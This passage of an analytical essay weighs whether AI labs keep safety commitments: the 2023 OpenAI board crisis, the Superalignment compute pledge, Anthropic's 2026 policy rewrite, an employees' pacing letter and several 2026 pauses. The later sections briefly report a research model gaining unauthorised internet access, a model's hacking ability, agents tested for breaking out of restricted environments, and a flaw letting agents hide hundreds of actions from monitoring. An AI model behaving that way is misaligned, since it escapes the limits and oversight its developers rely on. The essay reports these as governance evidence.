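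But the directors couldn't control the response. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman, as Good Morning America recounts. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened in a letter to follow them, and Sutskever, who had changed his mind, signed it. The board's own interim chief executives didn't support it either. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Mira Murati championed Altman's return, and her successor, Emmett Shear, threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

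The directors had the legal right to refuse, but they might then have governed a company with hardly any staff. A voting index would have given the employees and Microsoft no power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied in court that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports his testimony that Microsoft had asked the board for clarity while planning to hire Altman and other staff if necessary. That offer put enough pressure on the board that Microsoft didn't need to demand his return.

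Many people remember the crisis as a fight that a commercial faction won against a safety faction, and some of the testimony supports this view. McCauley told the court that directors had doubted whether the non-profit board was really overseeing the business as the stakes for AI safety rose (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner has said that Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board. She said he was angry about a paper she had co-written that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's (Fortune, 2024).

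Altman told the court that he hadn't been trying to deceive the board. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and found a breakdown in trust, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. Contrary to the popular explanation, it concluded that the board's decision to dismiss Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the board had the discretion to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal" (Fortune, 2024). Two directors who joined after the crisis, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, cited the review when they publicly rebutted Toner and McCauley, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*.

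The distinction between trust and safety is less sharp than this suggests, because directors who can't believe a chief executive also can't believe what he tells them about safety. Outsiders can't check how WilmerHale distinguished the two, because OpenAI didn't publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024).

The outcome resembled a compromise in some ways. Altman returned without a seat on the board, which he regained only in March 2024, and D'Angelo remained a director. But the terms were very unequal, since Altman got his job back while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all left the board. The faction view explains this result well if the winning faction includes people without votes. The crisis is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI would give up a safety rule for money, because the directors hadn't accused Altman of breaking one.

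### The promise to the Superalignment team

OpenAI had made a more specific promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team called Superalignment. The team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

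Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Press reports citing people close to the team alleged that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came near giving it the promised share. In reply to Leike, Altman agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

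OpenAI's 20% promise was hard to check because it could mean several things. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 10% of the total a year later and 2.5% after three years. If the 20% was a single budget spread evenly over four years, the team could expect only 5% of the 2023 amount each year. Only ten months of the four years had passed when the team's leaders resigned, so OpenAI could have said that most of the computing power was still to come, but this became much harder to believe once it dissolved the team.

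One explanation is that the team's opponents won in November 2023, when Sutskever lost his place on the board. This fits Leike's complaint, which concerned the months before his resignation. Another is that the balance inside the company had been shifting for much longer. Fortune (2024) reported that hundreds of people had joined since late 2022, many with backgrounds in product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier employees came from AI research or safety. On the bargain view, the safety researchers' influence would have fallen a little with each hiring round, until they lost a decision they would previously have won.

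If there was a takeover, the team's requests for computing power should have started failing around the end of 2023. If the shift was gradual, they should have been failing earlier, and other long-term research should have suffered too. Monthly figures for each team's computing power would probably show which happened, but outsiders don't have them. Demand for ChatGPT may also have left everyone short, in which case the team lost computing power to customers rather than to a rival faction.

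OpenAI kept some safety oversight after the team ended. Weeks later, Altman said he would lead a new Safety and Security Committee (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). This put him in charge of reviewing his own leadership's priorities, and Leike had resigned partly because he disagreed with those priorities.

### What people who left can tell us

Much of what outsiders know about these disputes comes from people who lost them. Toner, McCauley, Leike, Sutskever and Murati had all left OpenAI by the time they gave their best-known accounts. Murati testified that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

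Such accounts can make a lab look more one-sided than it is. Suppose safety staff win ten disputes and lose ten, with a different person leading each one. If one in five of those who lose resigns and speaks publicly, but only one in fifty of those who win does, on average ten of every eleven public accounts will describe a defeat, and a reader would conclude that safety staff almost never won.

The witnesses may have had other motives, since Musk runs a rival AI company and Sutskever and Murati have each founded one. But they testified under oath, and their descriptions of Altman agree, though people who worked together may have discussed their views of him years ago.

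People who stay also have reasons to slant their accounts. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, confirmed under questioning that his shares in the company were worth more than $10 million. Some critical accounts are probably missing, because until May 2024 departing employees could lose their shares under OpenAI's exit agreements if they criticised the company. The lawsuit also made some messages from the time public, and these don't depend on either group's memories.

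### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic could break that promise only by doing something visible. Version 3.0, from February 2026, changed the promise by separating what Anthropic planned to do in any case from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

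Anthropic explained the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which compared the old policy's results with what the company had hoped for. Anthropic reported some successes, saying that the old policy had pushed its staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months.

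Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Meanwhile, the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards for later models might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

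These reasons don't all support the same change. Uncertainty about thresholds is a reason to write better ones, or to act before a model clearly crosses them, which Anthropic says it did, but it isn't a reason to stop promising to pause. The argument about competitors is the one that supports dropping that promise. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do research at the frontier. The new text fits this argument fairly closely, because Anthropic's remaining duties to delay depend on where its competitors stand.

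A company that only wanted to keep its customers might have written the same text. The timing can also support either reading. Anthropic says it was more honest to change the rules before reaching the levels where it expected them to fail. It says it could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet. A critic can answer that a promise withdrawn before it becomes hard to keep never restrained anyone. The promise did restrain Anthropic in one respect, since the company activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025, but Anthropic says it could do this at reasonable cost.

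Dario Amodei was chief executive before and after the rewrite, so a change of leaders doesn't explain it, but a settlement between groups might. The new policy weakened one commitment and added public goals, regular Risk Reports and some outside review. The bargain view predicts this kind of partial retreat with compensation when delay starts to hurt the lab. Without the drafts, though, we can't rule out that a single group wrote the policy.

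Another decision in 2026 suggests that Anthropic doesn't always put business first. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that the company refused to let the American military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk". The same chief executive kept this costly restriction in the year he loosened another. Anthropic's reasoning about competitors may explain the difference. A company can keep out of surveillance by refusing to take part, even if a rival takes the contract, but a pause is meant to make the world safer and may not do so if others carry on. The refusal may also have helped Anthropic recruit staff, so it doesn't prove that money was unimportant.

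Frequent changes make it harder to test whether a lab follows its own rules. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between September 2023 and the end of 2025, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the later changes were clarifications, but an observer checking whether the lab kept its commitments still has to work out which version applied at the time.

### The employees' letter

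On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development. It didn't ask for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signers, said they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

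Managers signed the letter too, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, so it was not simply a safety faction's challenge to management. Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that by the next day the letter had 1,224 signatures and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made at the launch, in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, perhaps because they feared their employers or disliked publicity.

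Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that any lab that slowed down alone would put itself at too great a disadvantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated than if neither did.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows down | 3 | 0 |
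| Lab races | 4 | 1 |

If the rival slows down, the lab gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If the rival races, the lab gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. So both race and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had slowed down.

This limits what we can infer from a lab's conduct, because a lab that would gladly slow down if others did will race in this situation, and so will a lab that wants only profit. We could tell them apart only by seeing what each does when offered an enforceable agreement. Endorsing the letter doesn't settle the question, because it committed neither company to anything. But the argument also gives labs a convenient excuse, since any lab can say "we would stop if the others did" without having to act on it until the others stop.

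### When labs did slow down alone

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down on its own within months of the letter, which no lab would ever do if the numbers in the table were right.

| Lab | What it held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for deployment | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability |
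| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned training run | Several weeks | To collect more evidence that its models behaved as intended |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Investigation of incidents in testing |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
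| Anthropic, from November | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of safety, with no incident behind it |

OpenAI's treatment of its model Astra is the best example of a written rule guiding a lab's conduct. On 7 August, the company told a reporter that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as a requirement of the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had written that requirement more than a year earlier, before anyone knew which model would reach the threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading lab publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

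The rule took effect only when OpenAI decided that it applied. Nolan reports that in July some outside experts already thought the Hugging Face incident might have crossed the critical threshold, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed this. OpenAI also decided when the safeguards were good enough. On 1 September, 25 days after its first warning, it announced both that Astra met the threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient.

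Some of OpenAI's restraint went beyond what its rules required. The company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework. It had stopped many research jobs that let models run code, and it reported "great cost and delays". It also began to monitor all reinforcement learning that gave tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the models. This continuing use of computing power is better evidence of a lasting aim than a two-week pause, because a company can often make up for a pause by working faster afterwards.

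Altman led OpenAI throughout, so a change of leadership can't explain why it was more cautious than Leike had found it in 2024. Its staff may have had more influence. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety non-profit, as saying that without a pause even more researchers would have left. Four senior people had recently left, including Achiam and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. If the leaders paused to keep the remaining staff, the pause was partly a bargain with people whose only leverage was that they could resign.

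Both labs were also under strong outside pressure. The government had already made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, so part of the summer's restraint is not evidence about the labs' goals. On 3 September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), called the recent incidents a warning shot. Both labs were preparing to sell shares to the public.

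If this pressure would have moved any leadership, both labs should have responded at about the same time. Their pauses did come within two weeks of each other. On 14 August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. OpenAI announced its own pause four days later, and by the end of the month Anthropic had also halted some tests and training environments. Fortune (2026) attributes both labs' pauses partly to the growing concern. OpenAI had also had the more serious incident, so the difference in the labs' initial responses may not reflect a difference in aims.

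The faction view explains OpenAI's conduct well. An AI system that breaks into other companies' computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and frightens customers, so in August the people responsible for sales had their own reasons to want a pause. On this view, the safety staff got the pause they wanted without gaining any power.

The September pause ended on 1 October. Before then, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards,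 but they hadn't verified this. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the problem was solved when the pause ended.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Nine months after withdrawing its pledge to pause, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Amodei, argued that AI development should slow down enough to be safe, though he still thought that stopping it was neither feasible nor desirable. He considered six weeks a substantial delay when the leading American labs are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

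Nothing in Amodei's explanation suggests that the written policy required the delay. He said that Anthropic acted "proactively" and that no incident prompted it. The policy does require a delay if Anthropic is far enough ahead with a highly capable model, but he didn't rely on that clause. The delay counts against both the view that only binding rules restrain a lab and the view that the February rewrite proved Anthropic would never again give up ground. It fits the unified view if caution had become part of how the company works, but it also fits a leadership that wants to be careful and prefers to decide for itself when.

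Amodei recommended that all labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, but Anthropic, acting alone, adopted a wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A lab would leave such a gap if it feared losing its lead, but also if it wanted credit for caution without slowing down much. An agreement that bound its rivals would help show which motive it had, since only a lab that had feared losing its lead would then have a reason to adopt the full wait willingly.

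Anthropic had sold shares to the public earlier in November. The timing could suggest that it waited until it had the money before announcing a delay, but it also meant that the new shareholders could sell in response. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputes how much this record proves. He writes that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. He also thinks Anthropic speeds up the race it hopes to make safer. The first criticism is harder to answer, because a list of sacrifices leaves out the occasions when the company declined to make one.

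In February, Anthropic introduced public goals, one of which was to build an automated method of finding ways around its filters that did at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The company reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it finished this on 6 October, almost three months early. This is limited evidence that staff work towards the published goals, because nobody had to give up a launch to reach this one and Anthropic had been moderately confident of success when it chose it.

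Meeting the next goals may require more sacrifice. In October, Anthropic said it would produce a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The delayed training is due to start the same month, and Amodei has said that Anthropic will postpone it again if its safeguards aren't good enough. If they aren't, and a rival is about to overtake it, the company will have to decide whether to postpone, which its old policy had settled in advance.
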